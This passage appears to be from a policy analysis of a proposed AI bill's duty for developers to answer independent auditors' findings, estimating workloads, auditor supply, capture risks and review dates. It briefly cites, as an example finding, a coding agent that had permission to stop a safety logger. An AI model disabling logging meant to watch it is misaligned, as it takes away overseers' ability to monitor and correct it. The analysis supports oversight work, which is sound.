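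A separate clause should let the assessor decide what access is necessary, even where other laws would restrict it, while protecting customers' private data. Access to staff can matter more than access to files. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a million documents can leave an auditor as helpless as none. To find out why the coding agent had permission to stop the logger, an assessor would learn more from half an hour with the engineer who granted it than from documents.

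### The work behind 20 findings and 200

Nobody seems to have measured how many hours AI developers spend answering a finding, so any estimate depends on its assumptions. Suppose one finding in ten is serious, and answering it fully takes the developer 32 hours: 16 to reproduce and investigate the problem, six to write the answer, eight for managers and lawyers to review it, and two for an executive to sign off. The assessor would spend eight hours judging the answer and 40 retesting the repair. A minor finding would take the developer one hour and the assessor 15 minutes. These figures exclude the time spent on the repairs themselves.

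| | 20 findings | 200 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, full answers to serious findings only | 82 hours | 820 hours |
| Developer, full answers to everything | 640 hours | 6,400 hours |
| Assessor, full answers to serious findings only | about 100 hours | about 1,000 hours |
| Assessor, full answers to everything | 960 hours | 9,600 hours |

The developer has to do all of this work within 14 days, or ten working days. With 20 findings, one person could just about manage the lighter version. With 200, the lighter version would take ten people working on nothing else, and full answers to every finding would take 80 people. Some of those people would be the engineers who should be making the repairs.

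Few people understand a given safeguard well enough to answer for it, and a company can't hire more of them in two weeks. Money is much less of an obstacle, since 6,400 hours at $300 an hour comes to about $1.9 million.

The estimate is most sensitive to the share of serious findings. If the evaluator rates 60 of the 200 as serious, the developer's work rises from 820 hours to 2,060. The estimate also depends on the developer spending 32 hours on each serious finding. A developer could instead have one of its own models write all 200 answers in an afternoon, and those answers would be worth little if nobody had rerun a test first. Requiring the developer to try to reproduce each serious finding and include the result in its answer would keep most of the 16 hours of investigation in place. This adds work, but it is the part of the work most likely to teach the developer something.

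### Who would do the checking

Probably only about five companies would reach the bill's top tier. If each received two reports a year with 200 findings apiece, judging answers and retesting repairs would take assessors about 10,000 hours a year. Retesting 20 serious findings on each of four new models a year would add 16,000 hours across the five companies. At 1,700 working hours a year, the total comes to roughly 15 full-time people. If every finding needed a full answer and a retest on every new model, the work would take about 150 people. Neither figure includes the assessments that produce the findings.

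Fifteen people isn't many, but suitable ones are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understand. A team with excellent programmers but no biologist can retest the logger but has little to contribute on a pathogen. Demand also comes in bursts. An IVO with a week to judge the developer's answers to 200 findings would need about five people for that week, or 40 if every answer were a full one. The six companies in the White House accord also have the same deadline for hiring an auditor.

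Read literally, the July text could worsen the shortage at first, because licensing one IVO with room for two clients would start the one-year period for all five companies. The Under Secretary might then feel obliged to license weaker applicants, who would produce the kind of mistaken findings that make a duty to answer wasteful. Making the duty depend on total capacity would avoid this, but could delay the whole scheme if the market grew slowly.

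The bill lets IVOs subcontract to specialists, and it orders GAO to report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose an accreditation programme that certifies auditors at different levels, and a body modelled on the PCAOB to audit the auditors. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), concludes that the state will have to strengthen its supply of evaluators. None of these measures would produce many experienced people within a year.

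Placing evaluators permanently inside the companies, as Amodei suggests, would save the evaluators time because they would already know whom to ask. Edwards calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo expects evaluators who go to Friday drinks with the staff to find it hard to criticise them afterwards. Rotating evaluators between companies might help, though with each move they would lose the use of some of their knowledge of the company, which was the reason for placing them there.

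While capacity is short, paperwork is the safest thing to cut. Evaluators can report fewer minor findings, and companies' internal teams can retest more of the moderately serious ones. Outside retests of the most serious findings should be cut last, because better paperwork can't fix a mistake there.

### A review date for the rule

According to *Trust but Verify*, passing AI laws early may entrench policies that don't work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disposition requirement written in 2027 would rest largely on evidence from audits, hospitals and chemical plants, so its drafters should expect to get parts of it wrong.

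The July text requires the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and the size thresholds every two years, and to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. It does not require a review of whether the 14-, 7- and 30-day deadlines lead to any fixes.

A review after two years could show how well the requirement works if the regulator collected data from the first day on the share of serious findings whose fixes pass an outside retest, how often a fault returns in the next model, how many refusals to act on a finding the evaluator later accepts, and how many weeks of access evaluators receive. Two years would also be long enough for a randomised trial of written answers.

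The rule could expire after the review unless Congress renewed it, or continue unless Congress changed it. Expiry would force a decision, but developers might stall until the date passed, and few people would start an assessment company that could lose its market in two years. Continuation would give assessors more certainty, but requirements that have stopped working often stay in place because nobody acts to remove them. A reasonable compromise would keep the duties on serious findings by default and let the duty to list minor ones lapse unless the data showed that someone had used the list.
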